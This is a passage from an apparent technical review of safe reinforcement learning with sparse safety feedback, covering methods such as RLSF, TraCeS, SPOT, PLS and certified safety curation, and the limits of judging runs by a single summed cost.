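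Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks and three driving scenarios, using a program to supply the verdicts. On seven of the 11 tasks, its return was within about 80 percent of the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that is given the true costs and adjusts a penalty weight. But only the seven tasks with a budget of 0 used one verdict per trajectory. The four tasks with moving or static obstacles and all the driving scenarios used a verdict for every step. In the driving scenarios, an untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have been marked unsafe.

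They also tried raising the budget to compensate for the inflated costs, which improved performance in a task where a car drives in a circle. But the guarantee no longer holds if the increase exceeds the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

### TraCeS

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes that the agent knows neither the costs nor the budget. A direct approach would learn both by predicting that a trajectory is acceptable with probability σ(b − Σc), where b is the learned budget and Σc is the sum of the learned costs. Many combinations of b and Σc would then fit the labels equally well, because adding the same number to both leaves the prediction unchanged.

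TraCeS avoids this by learning only probabilities. A neural network processes the trajectory step by step and gives each step a factor pₜ between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the rule is the product p₀p₁p₂…. For three steps with factors of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.90, it is about 0.53, and the second step accounts for most of the drop. Because factors never exceed 1, the product can't rise. This suits a budget on non-negative costs, where a violation is permanent, but not a threshold on return, where the running total may recover after crossing it.

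RLSF also multiplies probabilities, but its factor for a step depends only on the current state and action. The TraCeS network keeps a summary of the trajectory so far, so the same action can get different factors at different times. With the cart's speeding budget of 1, the first step at speed 3 should have a factor near 1 and the second a factor near 0. The policy also takes the summary as an input, much as a Sauté policy takes the remaining budget.

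### A required rate instead of a budget

In place of the unknown budget, the engineer chooses the share q of trajectories that must be acceptable, 0.9 by default. Unlike a budget, this number doesn't depend on the units of cost. Low and colleagues define the cost of a step as −ln pₜ, so the costs add up to minus the logarithm of the product. They then require that

average of Σ(−ln pₜ) ≤ −ln q,

which for q = 0.9 gives a budget of about 0.105. This is the usual form of a constrained Markov decision process, so existing algorithms can solve it. By Jensen's inequality, any policy that meets this limit also has an average predicted probability of at least q.

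The reverse is not true, and the difference can be large. Suppose the network gives 95 percent of a policy's trajectories a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0.001. The average probability is 0.95, well above 0.9, but the average cost is 0.35, more than three times the limit. With predictions this sharp, the cost limit allows at most 1.5 percent of trajectories to be unacceptable, while an average probability of 0.9 would allow 10 percent. Low and colleagues expect the difference to shrink during training as the predictions vary less between trajectories. But accurate predictions are close to 0 or 1, so they vary little only when nearly all trajectories have the same label.

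Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its trajectories.
2. When enough have accumulated, request verdicts for those whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size.
3. Retrain the network on all the verdicts collected so far.
4. Compute the cost −ln pₜ for each step of the current trajectories.
5. Update the policy and the penalty weight with PPO-Lagrangian.

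Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, each with a true budget of 25 that the agent did not know. The table gives the average reward and cost of the final policies on five of them. The baseline is the direct approach, which learns the costs and the budget together.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian (knows costs and budget) | RLSF (knows budget) | Baseline (knows neither) | TraCeS (knows neither) |
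|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6, 21.5 | 41.9, 1.6 | 40.2, 25.3 | 43.2, 16.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3, 23.5 | 14.3, 33.8 | 18.0, 28.2 | 17.4, 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313, 14.4 | 2,221, 5.8 | 3,097, 20.3 | 2,885, 19.5 |
| Hopper | 1,046, 29.1 | 1,578, 20.4 | 1,620, 284.2 | 1,611, 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682, 10.3 | 2,798, 0.3 | 2,491, 16.7 | 2,211, 24.1 |

TraCeS had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, compared with five for the baseline and seven for PPO-Lagrangian. RLSF stayed below 25 on seven of the eight tasks it could run, often with a cost far below the budget, as expected from a method that overestimates costs. On Walker2d, RLSF still earned more reward than TraCeS, with a cost near zero, but it used nearly three times as many labelled trajectories.

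These are averages over trajectories, whereas TraCeS is meant to control the share of trajectories that are acceptable. On BallRun, its average cost was 24.7. That average doesn't show how much the costs varied, so it can't establish whether 90 percent of the trajectories were within the budget of 25.

### How much feedback TraCeS needs

The main experiments used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, but each trajectory had many labels. A program gave a verdict every 20 steps on the longer tasks, or 50 verdicts for a 1,000-step episode, and every 5 steps on the shorter ones. Because a violation is permanent, these verdicts show in which interval it happened. The network was also pretrained on recorded data, which the counts leave out. On four tasks without this pretraining, the policies still had average costs below 25.

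When each of 5,000 trajectories had a single label, given at the end, two of four tasks stayed within the cost budget of 25. The other two exceeded it, with average costs of 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on AntRun. The number of trajectories mattered less than the extra labels. With 1,000 trajectories and the usual labels along the way, all 12 tasks stayed below 25, although Walker2d's reward fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

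Choosing which trajectories to label also helped. When TraCeS picked its 1,000 trajectories at random, it exceeded the cost budget on Hopper and BallRun. Wrong labels hurt some tasks more than others. With 5 percent of labels wrong, the average cost on Hopper rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while the other three tasks tested stayed within budget. With 20 percent wrong, three of the four exceeded the budget. AntRun was only slightly over, at 25.8, but its reward fell by more than a third.

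In a small test with a person as the judge, a simulated two-legged runner had to stay upright for 150 steps. After 100 labelled trajectories per training run, the runner stayed upright in 66.7 percent of test trajectories with TraCeS, 50.0 percent with RLSF and 33.3 percent with the baseline. The ranking is uncertain because each method had only three training runs and the results varied a lot. Even the TraCeS rate is well below the default requirement of 90 percent.

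The learned costs don't show how harmful each step was. If a trajectory exceeds a budget of 25 on the last of 26 equally harmful steps, only that step changes the verdict, and the learned cost tends to peak around it. Low and colleagues therefore treat the learned cost as a training signal, not an estimate of the true cost. The product alone also doesn't warn of irrecoverable states, because a correct verdict stays "safe" until the harm happens.

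### Estimating the threshold from noisy readings

In some settings, the agent gets only noisy observations of the threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car on unfamiliar roads, where traffic laws or the weather change what is safe. In the paper's model, the agent gets a random reading of the threshold at every state-action pair it visits. The expected total of a safety signal must be at least the threshold, so a higher threshold is stricter.

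Their method, SPOT (Stochastic Pessimistic-Optimistic Thresholding), averages the readings from a recent fraction of the episodes, such as the latest half. This window grows as training goes on, so old readings eventually drop out while the number of readings increases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every estimate is at most

√(4H² · ln(mSAHT/δ)/N),

where H is the number of steps per episode, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, T the number of episodes, and N the number of readings in the window for that pair and step. With H = 10, one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.01, an error of at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 requires about 8,850 readings.

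A cautious agent adds this margin to its estimate, and a bolder one subtracts it. Zuo and He prove that for both agents, the total reward lost compared with the best policy and the total shortfall against the constraint grow no faster than about √T. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero, but early episodes may still be unsafe. The cautious agent violates the constraint less but loses more reward.

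The error bound seems to hold only if the threshold's average stays the same, although Zuo and He also want to handle changing environments. Suppose the threshold jumps from 2 to 8 after episode 5,000 and the agent gets one reading per episode. At episode 6,000, a window covering the latest half of the readings contains 2,000 from before the jump and 1,000 from after it, and their average is 4. The estimate is off by 4, while the formula gives a maximum error of about 1.7 in the example above.

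SPOT also needs numerical readings. A road sign or a sensor can provide them, but a person who only accepts or rejects trajectories can't.

### Tuning the targets of a trained policy

Even when the engineer knows the budget, a policy may need a different number as its input. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) usually takes the budget as its target cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the actual cost can be well above the target on one task and well below it on another. The engineer therefore has to run the policy to learn how target costs correspond to actual costs.

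Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS) leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts only its target return and target cost. It models the actual return and cost as functions of these targets with Gaussian processes, which estimate the results for untried targets and the uncertainty of those estimates. A theorem justifies this for nearly deterministic tasks that the recorded data cover well enough. In such tasks, the difference between the targets and the actual results is a smooth random function plus a small bias, and the random part shrinks as the number of recorded trajectories grows.

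PLS starts from a pair of targets known to be safe. It tries a new pair only if a cautious upper estimate of its cost is within the budget. At first it chooses pairs that could enlarge the set classed as safe, and later it chooses the pair in that set with the most promising return. With 100 candidate pairs and a 5 percent error probability, the upper estimate at the tenth trial is about five standard deviations above the mean.

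If the model's assumptions hold, the probability that every pair PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget is at least 95 percent in this example. The guarantee doesn't cover the cost of individual trajectories. Wachi and colleagues warn that a few unsafe trials may occur in practice, because an accurate Gaussian process model isn't always available.

On nine simulated tasks with a budget of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost within the budget on every task. CDT with the usual targets exceeded the budget on two tasks. On AntCircle, tuning the targets reduced CDT's cost from 2.23 to 0.77 times the budget and its scaled reward from 0.47 to 0.41. On Hopper, where CDT used only 12 percent of its budget, tuning raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83.

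Tuning works only if the policy responds to its targets and at least one pair is safe, and neither is certain. Su and colleagues found that lowering the cost target hardly changed CDT's cost on one driving task. PLS also varies the target return, which might help, but its tests did not include the driving tasks.

### What each method needs and leaves open

| Method | What people or the environment must supply | What remains undetermined |
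|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of equal-length segments | which of two segments is better | the constant per step, and the threshold |
| Safe RLHF | comparisons, and a harmful or harmless label for each response | how often responses are harmful at a given average cost |
| RLSF | verdicts on segments, and the budget | which steps of an unsafe segment did the harm |
| TraCeS | verdicts on trajectories or their beginnings, and a required rate | the true costs and the true budget |
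| SPOT | noisy readings of the threshold, and a measured safety signal | the exact threshold after finitely many readings |
| PLS | measured costs, the budget, recorded data and one safe pair of targets | whether a different policy would do better |

The methods that need the least input from people are also the hardest to adapt when the tolerance for harm changes. Suppose an operator who has accepted 25 unsafe steps per trajectory decides to accept only 10. With PLS, the engineer enters the new budget and tunes the targets again, without retraining the network. With RLSF, the learned state costs remain valid, and only the policy needs retraining. TraCeS needs new verdicts because the old ones reflect the old tolerance, under which a trajectory with 15 unsafe steps was acceptable. Raising the required rate from 0.9 to 0.99 would only make the agent meet the old standard more often, so the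 new verdicts would still be needed.

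## Calibrating the threshold with a small labelled sample

A score learned from comparisons ranks trajectories but doesn't set a threshold. To choose one, an engineer can label a small random sample and see how far down the ranking the trajectories are still mostly safe. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming use such a sample to select training data for offline reinforcement learning. Their guarantee limits the chance of approving a selection in which more than a chosen share of the trajectories is unsafe. What they call a certificate is this statistical guarantee about a dataset, not a barrier certificate. If the sample doesn't support the guarantee at any threshold, the method issues no certificate, which they call refusal.

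### How certified safety curation works

The method has five steps:

1. Learn a value for each state from 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips, each pair marked only with which clip is safer.
2. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the dataset and label each one unsafe if it exceeded the budget.
4. Go through a fixed list of thresholds, strictest first: the top 15 percent of scores, the top 20 percent, and so on down to the top 70 percent. Test each one, stop at the first failure, and keep the last threshold that passed.
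5. Train a policy to imitate the trajectories above that threshold.

Such comparisons leave a constant per step undetermined, but this constant shifts every average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The method never uses a numerical cost, whereas TraC requires knowing whether each trajectory exceeded the budget.

### Testing one threshold

Let α be the largest acceptable share of unsafe trajectories and δ the acceptable probability of a false certificate. Haroon and Fleming use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15 percent. The p-value is the probability of finding so few unsafe trajectories among them if more than a quarter of the top 15 percent were really unsafe. The threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ.

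The binomial distribution gives a good approximation, with each of the 30 labels having a 25 percent chance of being "unsafe":

| Unsafe among 30 | Chance of this many or fewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | pass |
| 3 | 3.7% | pass |
| 4 | 9.8% | pass |
| 5 | 20.3% | fail |

The top 15 percent therefore passes if at most 4 of the 30 sampled trajectories are unsafe. That is 13 percent of the sample, about 12 points below the 25 percent limit, to allow for chance in the sample.

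The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite set. Let the selection contain N trajectories, of which m have labels and k of those are unsafe. The smallest number of unsafe trajectories that breaks the limit is K = ⌊αN⌋ + 1. The p-value is

p = Σ C(K, i) · C(N−K, m−i) / C(N, m),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. If the selection had more than K unsafe trajectories, finding only k would be even less likely, so the test covers those cases too. For a dataset of 2,000 trajectories, N is 300 and K is 76, and the chance of at most 4 unsafe labels out of 30 falls from 9.8 to 8.0 percent. The binomial version suits problems without a finite dataset. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses it to decide when a language model can stop reasoning early.

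The next table gives the tests behind four certificates. The numbers of unsafe labels follow from the p-values.

| Task | Labels above the threshold | Unsafe among them | p-value | True unsafe share of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 28 | 2 | 0.014 | 19.2% |
| Walker2d | 42 | 5 | 0.027 | 13.9% |
| CarGoal1 | 31 | 4 | 0.068 | 17.5% |
| PointGoal1 | 28 | 3 | 0.044 | 12.2% |

All four selections meet the 25 percent limit, but each has a higher share of unsafe trajectories than its labelled sample. On HalfCheetah, the share is 7 percent in the sample and 19 percent in the whole selection. Some such bias is inevitable, because a selection is certified only when few trajectories in its sample are labelled unsafe.

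### Why the order of the tests matters

If the test for each of the twelve thresholds on the list has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad one, the chance of passing at least one bad threshold might be much higher than 10 percent. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

A threshold is bad if more than a quarter of the trajectories it selects are unsafe. To return any bad threshold, the method must pass the first bad one on the list. The chance of that is at most δ, so the chance of a false certificate is also at most δ, however long the list is.

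This argument doesn't assume that the unsafe share rises further down the list, or that the score is useful. With a useless score, the method issues few certificates. The score and the list must not depend on which trajectories the engineer draws for labelling, because otherwise the engineer could pick thresholds that happen to look good in the sample.

By the binomial approximation, the first three thresholds pass with at most 4 unsafe trajectories out of 30, 6 out of 40 and 8 out of 50. If a sample has 3, 6 and 10, the third threshold fails and the method certifies the top 20 percent. The next ten labels might all be "safe", and 10 unsafe out of 60 would pass a test on its own, but the method stops at the first failure. Continuing would add another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

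The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Each test would then need a p-value of at most 0.0083, and the top 15 percent would pass only with at most 1 unsafe trajectory out of 30. On PointGoal1, the correction would give a certificate in about 30 percent of random samples, compared with 65 percent for ordered testing. The US Food and Drug Administration describes both methods in its guidance on drug trials that measure several outcomes.

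### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on fifteen tasks from the DSRL benchmark, with five training runs per task. When no threshold passed, they used the 200 labels to compute a cautious lower estimate of the safe share of the whole dataset, and kept that fraction from the top of the ranking, without a certificate. For example, if 60 of the 200 labels were safe, they would keep about the top 26 percent.

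The table gives the average reward and cost for nine of the tasks. The budget is 20 for the first five and 25 for the rest.

| Task | Imitating all data | Imitating the truly safe trajectories | Calibrated selection | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,596, 106 | 2,170, 3 | 2,124, 3 | yes |
| Walker2d | 2,698, 10 | 2,700, 5 | 2,661, 1 | yes |
| Ant | 2,876, 175 | 2,871, 6 | 2,499, 1 | no |
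| Hopper | 993, 131 | 365, 18 | 998, 3 | no |
| Swimmer | 120, 92 | 119, 37 | 116, 59 | no |
| CarGoal1 | 15.6, 22.4 | 10.1, 9.0 | 8.5, 7.9 | yes |
| PointGoal1 | 17.5, 36.9 | 10.4, 12.6 | 7.2, 8.7 | yes |
| PointButton2 | 11.7, 66.6 | 6.0, 32.9 | 4.4, 28.4 | no |
| PointCircle2 | 42.0, 158.8 | 36.8, 44.2 | 35.8, 87.2 | no |

The policies had an average cost within the budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, four with a certificate and eight without. Imitating the truly safe trajectories, which requires a label for every trajectory, also kept the average cost within the budget on twelve. Both approaches exceeded it on Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2. This is a good result for 200 labels and a set of comparisons, although the reward was often lower. On PointButton1, a task not in the table, the calibrated policy stayed within the budget but had a reward of −0.1, compared with 1.6 for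 imitating the safe trajectories and 7.5 for imitating everything.

The comparisons contributed less than one might expect. A classifier trained on the 200 labels alone selected data that led to safe policies on eleven tasks. It succeeded on eleven tasks with 50 labels, twelve with 100 and thirteen with 400. But labels used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it, so Haroon and Fleming tried training on half of the 200 labels and calibrating on the other half. This kept about as many tasks within budget, and 9 percent of runs got a certificate, compared with 11 percent for the full method. An engineer who finds labels easier to collect than comparisons could reasonably skip the comparisons.

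### Selecting by return

Haroon and Fleming also selected trajectory sets of the same size, either by return or at random. Policies trained on the highest-return trajectories exceeded the budget on all fifteen tasks, and those trained on random selections exceeded it on fourteen. Return and cost are positively correlated in all of these datasets, so selecting by return tends to favour the more harmful trajectories.

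Reversing the rule doesn't solve the problem. Policies trained on the lowest-return trajectories stayed within budget on eight tasks but had average costs of 109 on HalfCheetah and 189 on Ant. The HalfCheetah policy's cost was this high even though the trajectories selected to train it averaged 40, compared with 115 for the whole dataset. Haroon and Fleming suggest that low-return behaviour is too incoherent to imitate reliably.

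Return can still be useful for choosing among trajectories after the safety selection. On the four certified tasks, average costs stayed within budget when training used only the higher-return half of the selection. This step weakens the guarantee, because if all the unsafe trajectories have high returns, their share could double from 25 to 50 percent. On Hopper, which had no certificate, the same step raised the average cost to 82.

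### Why the method selects whole trajectories

Another option is to keep all the trajectories and give better steps more weight in training. Advantage-weighted regression, a common method of this kind, weights each step by e^(A/β), where A estimates how good the step was and β controls how much the weights differ.

Haroon and Fleming tested whether errors in the learned values caused the poor results by replacing them with exact values, equal to minus the true cost of each step. The resulting policies had average costs of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. When the exact values also included discounted future costs, the averages were 297 and 251. Imitating all the data without weights had given 106 and 175.

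An artificial example shows how weighting can fail. An agent takes T steps along a corridor, choosing a safe or a risky action at each step, and the budget allows no risky actions. In the data, 20 percent of trajectories are entirely safe, and in the others each action is safe with probability 0.7. Overall, 76 percent of the actions are safe. The state records only the position, so a policy trained on single steps can't reproduce the difference between careful and careless trajectories. If safe actions get 20 times the weight of risky ones, the policy chooses the safe action with probability

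(0.76 × 20)/(0.76 × 20 + 0.24) ≈ 0.984.

The policy's chance of completing 100 steps safely is then 21 percent. For a 95 percent chance over 1,000 steps, safe actions would need about 6,200 times the weight. Selecting the trajectories without risky actions leaves the policy no unsafe actions to imitate, so it is safe for any T.

Weighting does better in practice because real states usually carry some information about what the agent has done. With the *learned* values, it stayed within budget on seven of the nine tasks in this comparison, one fewer than the calibrated selection. The learned values fall as a violation approaches, whereas the exact cost of a step doesn't indicate that one is coming. But the weighted policies sometimes hardly performed the task, earning rewards of 544 on HalfCheetah and 76 on Hopper. On PointGoal1, weighting earned more reward than selection (13.7 compared with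 7.2), and its cost of 22.1 was within the budget of 25. The case for whole trajectories is therefore strong on average but doesn't hold for every task.

Selecting shorter segments worked badly. Policies trained on all the truly safe segments stayed within budget on only two of the fifteen tasks. A safe segment may come from a trajectory that was about to cause harm.

### Other tasks and other algorithms

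Haroon and Fleming applied the method, with all settings unchanged, to five tasks from the Bullet suite with a budget of 10. All five policies stayed within budget, but the method issued a certificate for CarRun in all five runs, for DroneRun in one, and for BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle in none.

On DroneRun, the cost fell to zero, but the reward also fell, from 383 to 42. CDT, trained on the full data with a cost for every step, earned a reward of 402 on this task, with a cost of 2.9. With a target cost of 2, CDT was safe on all five tasks and earned more than the calibrated selection on each. When reliable costs are available and the algorithm responds to its target cost, there is little reason to use the weaker labels.

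The selection is more useful where lowering CDT's target cost doesn't bring it within budget. On eight navigation tasks in the main experiment, CDT exceeded the budget at every target cost, even when the target was a fifth of the budget. Two of these tasks, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, had certified selections. Retraining CDT on those selections cut its average cost from 36.9 to 6.8 on CarGoal1 and from 36.8 to 5.4 on PointGoal1, but its reward also fell sharply, from 26.1 to 7.5 and from 20.2 to 5.2 respectively.

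The acceptable unsafe share, α, depends on the algorithm that will use the data. At α = 0.25, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 runs on certified selections. At α = 0.40, it stayed within budget on only 14 of 24 selections, while plain imitation did so on 22. CDT targets high returns, so it is more likely to copy the unsafe trajectories that produced them.

### When the method refuses

The method issues a certificate exactly when the first threshold passes. For a given number of labels, the probability of this depends only on the unsafe share of the top 15 percent. By the binomial approximation with 30 labels there, it is:

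| True unsafe share of the top 15 percent | Chance of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 25% | 10% |

A selection with 15 percent unsafe trajectories is well within the limit but fails almost half the time, so a refusal doesn't show that the data are bad.

More labels raise the chance of a certificate if the true share is below the limit α. A 50 percent chance takes about 140 labels on PointGoal1, about 500 on HalfCheetah and about 1,060 on CarGoal2. Halving the gap between α and the true share roughly triples the number of labels needed. If the true share in the top 15 percent is above α, the chance of a certificate stays at or below δ however many labels are used.

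Certifying four tasks was partly luck. When Haroon and Fleming repeatedly drew new samples of 200 labels, Walker2d was certified in about half of the draws and HalfCheetah in a quarter. Summed over all fifteen tasks, these rates imply that one sample per task would certify about two tasks on average.

### The error rate among certificates

The guarantee limits how often the method issues a false certificate, counting all samples, including those that lead to refusal. It doesn't limit the share of issued certificates that are false. In the repeated draws, the first rate never exceeded 7.8 percent, but the second was often higher:

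| Task | Samples with a certificate | Samples with a false certificate | False share of certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

On PointGoal2, every selection on the list was over the limit, so any certificate had to be false. An engineer with a single sample and a certificate can't tell directly whether the task is like PointGoal1 or PointGoal2.

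Dividing δ by the probability of getting a certificate gives an upper bound on the share of certificates that are false, about 15 percent for PointGoal1 and 42 percent for HalfCheetah. In practice, that probability has to be estimated from the same 200 labels. Haroon and Fleming tested the estimated bound on 40 combinations of task and learned score. It held in all 24 where at least a tenth of the samples led to a certificate, but in only one of the other 16, where certificates were rarer and also less trustworthy.

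Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* about their certificate for language models that decline uncertain questions. Once a threshold has passed the test, the certificate provides no stated confidence, even if the model declines every question after a failed test.

### From safe data to a safe policy

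The certificate covers only the training data, so a policy trained on that data can still exceed the cost budget. On Swimmer, only 14.5 percent of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policies had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. A larger selection from the same ranking led to an average cost of 15, so the smaller one may have left too little data to imitate. The results also varied widely between training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even a selection with no unsafe trajectories led to a cost of 37.

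The certificate can also be stricter than necessary. Under a budget of 25, trajectories with costs of 26 and 200 count equally as unsafe, so a selection may exceed the 25 percent limit and still produce a policy whose average cost is within budget.

Once a policy has been trained, test runs can measure its safety directly. Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 new episodes. On ten of the fifteen tasks, they could confirm, at 90 percent confidence for each policy, that the expected cost was within budget for every training run. Individual episodes could still exceed the budget. Pooled over all tasks, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation was 22 percent for policies that imitated the calibrated selection, 24 percent for those that imitated the truly safe trajectories, and 63 percent for those that imitated all trajectories.

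If test runs are too dangerous, one can add a safeguard during operation instead. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people stop a robot's trajectory when it becomes unsafe, and the method learns from these stops to give warnings, which can switch the robot to a backup mode. The method's statistical guarantee applies to the warnings.

### Labels from people

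Haroon and Fleming took all their labels and comparisons from the benchmark's cost function. They used the true costs to choose which clips to compare, drawing them from the safest and the most harmful quarters of the data. An engineer without a cost function couldn't select clips this way, and comparisons between more similar trajectories would probably produce a less accurate score. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) includes tests with real human feedback, but its method offers no statistical guarantee.

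Wrong comparisons don't invalidate the certificate. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30 percent of the comparisons, the score got worse, but the rate of false certificates never exceeded δ. They didn't add errors to the 200 labels. Such errors matter more because the test treats the labels as correct. If a person misses one in five of the unsafe trajectories, a selection that is 31 percent unsafe appears to be about 25 percent unsafe. Collecting more labels from the same person would not correct this error.

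## Runs that a single total misjudges

A single total can misjudge a run even when the labels are correct, the reward scale is known and the threshold is well chosen. A threshold on summed per-step rewards or costs can't reproduce some verdicts, whatever the rewards or costs are. It could reproduce others, but only with a reward or cost that the engineer doesn't have.

### Exactly one valve

Suppose a controller passes two valves in turn and either opens each one or leaves it shut. Exactly one must end up open, because pressure builds up if both are shut and the tank drains if both are open. The state records only which valve the controller has reached. Let a₁ be the reward for opening the first valve and a₀ the reward for leaving it shut, and let b₁ and b₀ be the same for the second. A threshold θ labels all four runs correctly only if

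- a₁ + b₀ ≥ θ (only the first valve open, safe)
- a₀ + b₁ ≥ θ (only the second valve open, safe)
- a₁ + b₁ < θ (both open, unsafe)
- a₀ + b₀ < θ (both shut, unsafe)

Adding the first two inequalities gives a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁ ≥ 2θ, and adding the last two gives a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁ < 2θ. These can't both be true, so no choice of rewards and threshold works. The contradiction remains with discounting, which only multiplies b₀ and b₁ by γ, and with a budget on costs, which reverses all four inequalities.

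Two thresholds would solve this particular problem. The reward could be 1 for each open valve, with only a total of exactly 1 counting as safe. But two thresholds fail if there are three valves and an even number must be open. The total with all valves shut must lie between the thresholds, and opening any single valve must move it above or below them. At least two valves move the total in the same direction, so opening both also moves it outside the thresholds, although that run is safe.

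Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study this limitation in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They define a trajectory ordering as a partial ranking of all trajectories of a given length from a given start state. A reward function realises the ordering if its returns agree with every comparison. Safe and unsafe labels are a simple case, with every safe trajectory ranked above every unsafe one and no other pairs ranked. In the valve example, two comparisons are enough for a contradiction. Ranking "open, shut" above "open, open" requires b₀ > b₁, while ranking "shut, open" above "shut, shut" requires b₁ > b₀.

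"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some trajectory orderings cannot be realised by any Markov reward function, which is one that depends only on the current step. The same is true of some rankings of policies and some sets of acceptable policies. In one example, which has the same structure as the valves, an agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward function that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another example, the agent must keep moving in the same direction, whatever it is, on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

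Abel and colleagues show that linear programming can efficiently find a suitable reward function for a finite environment, or determine that none exists. An engineer with a set of labelled trajectories could run this test before looking for a threshold. A positive result applies only to the environment tested, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them.

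### What memory repairs

The valve problem goes away if the state also records whether the first valve is open. The cost can then be 1 for treating the second valve the same way as the first, with a budget of 0. Sauté RL adds similar memory to the state by recording the remaining budget.

A reward machine provides such memory in a general form. It is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and bases the reward on that state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that reward machines can express but Markov rewards can't. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches A", can also express this ranking. In deterministic settings such a formula only sorts policies into two classes, which limits its use for ranking, but two classes are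 enough for a safety label. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple way of constructing states resolves a counterexample from Abel and colleagues.

A threshold on total reward can express any labelling of finite runs if the state contains the whole history, because the reward for the last step can then be the label. But hardly any two runs would share a state, so the agent would learn little from one run about the next. A shorter memory avoids this only if the engineer knows which events to record.

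### Equal totals, unequal harm

Even when a safety requirement can be expressed as a sum of costs, the total can be the same for harms that people would judge very differently. Suppose a robot arm may press on its surroundings with at most 200 newtons, and each step adds a cost of 1 for every newton above that limit. One run presses with 201 newtons for 300 steps, and another strikes a shelf once with 500 newtons. Both runs have a total cost of 300, so any threshold on the total gives them the same label.

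| Measure | 201 N for 300 steps | 500 N for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the excess force | 300 | 300 |
| Steps above the limit | 300 | 1 |
| Largest excess | 1 N | 300 N |

No threshold on the first measure gives the runs different labels. A threshold on the second can label the gentle run unsafe and the impact safe, but never the reverse. Squaring the excess over 200 newtons before summing gives the impact a much higher total, but 90,000 steps at 201 newtons would still have the same total as one step at 500.

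One remedy is to score only the worst moment, as the minimum-over-time value does. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its severity index divides the largest excess over a limit by an amount fixed for that limit, here 200 newtons, and caps the result at 1. The gentle run scores 0.005 and the impact scores 1. A run that breaks several limits gets the highest of its scores. The index doesn't count repetition, so one step at 201 newtons scores the same as 300 such steps, and the cap gives impacts of 400 and 4,000 newtons the same score.

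The length of a violation also depends on the type of harm. Fan and colleagues found that in runs that broke a force limit, the longest violation had a median length of one control step on tabletop tasks and four on kitchen tasks. When the robot pushed aside an object it should have left alone, the violation typically lasted more than 40 steps, because the object stayed out of place. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a nudged object would therefore usually add at least ten times as much to the total as a violent impact.

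Setting a separate budget for each kind of harm avoids having to decide how much of one equals another. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separately monitors force, heat, distance to boundaries, distance between the robot's arms, and the order of actions. It reports a total cost and also exposure time, which is the number of steps on which at least one measurement is in a warning zone or beyond its limit. In one run, a robot lifted a pot successfully but was exposed for 62 percent of the time. It was too near a boundary for about 60 percent of the run and too near a heat source for about 40 percent. Only the boundary measurement crossed its hard limit, so a record of hard violations alone would have left out the heat exposure.

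For the arm, one budget could limit the total excess force and another the largest single excess. A run would count as safe only if it stayed within both. This requires more thresholds, and an agent that tracks its remaining budgets needs one extra state variable for each. A single total is enough if the aim is only to detect disasters and episodes have a maximum length. The cost assigned to one disaster must then exceed the budget, and the total cost of a full episode of minor events must stay within it.

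### Reward faults and functional faults

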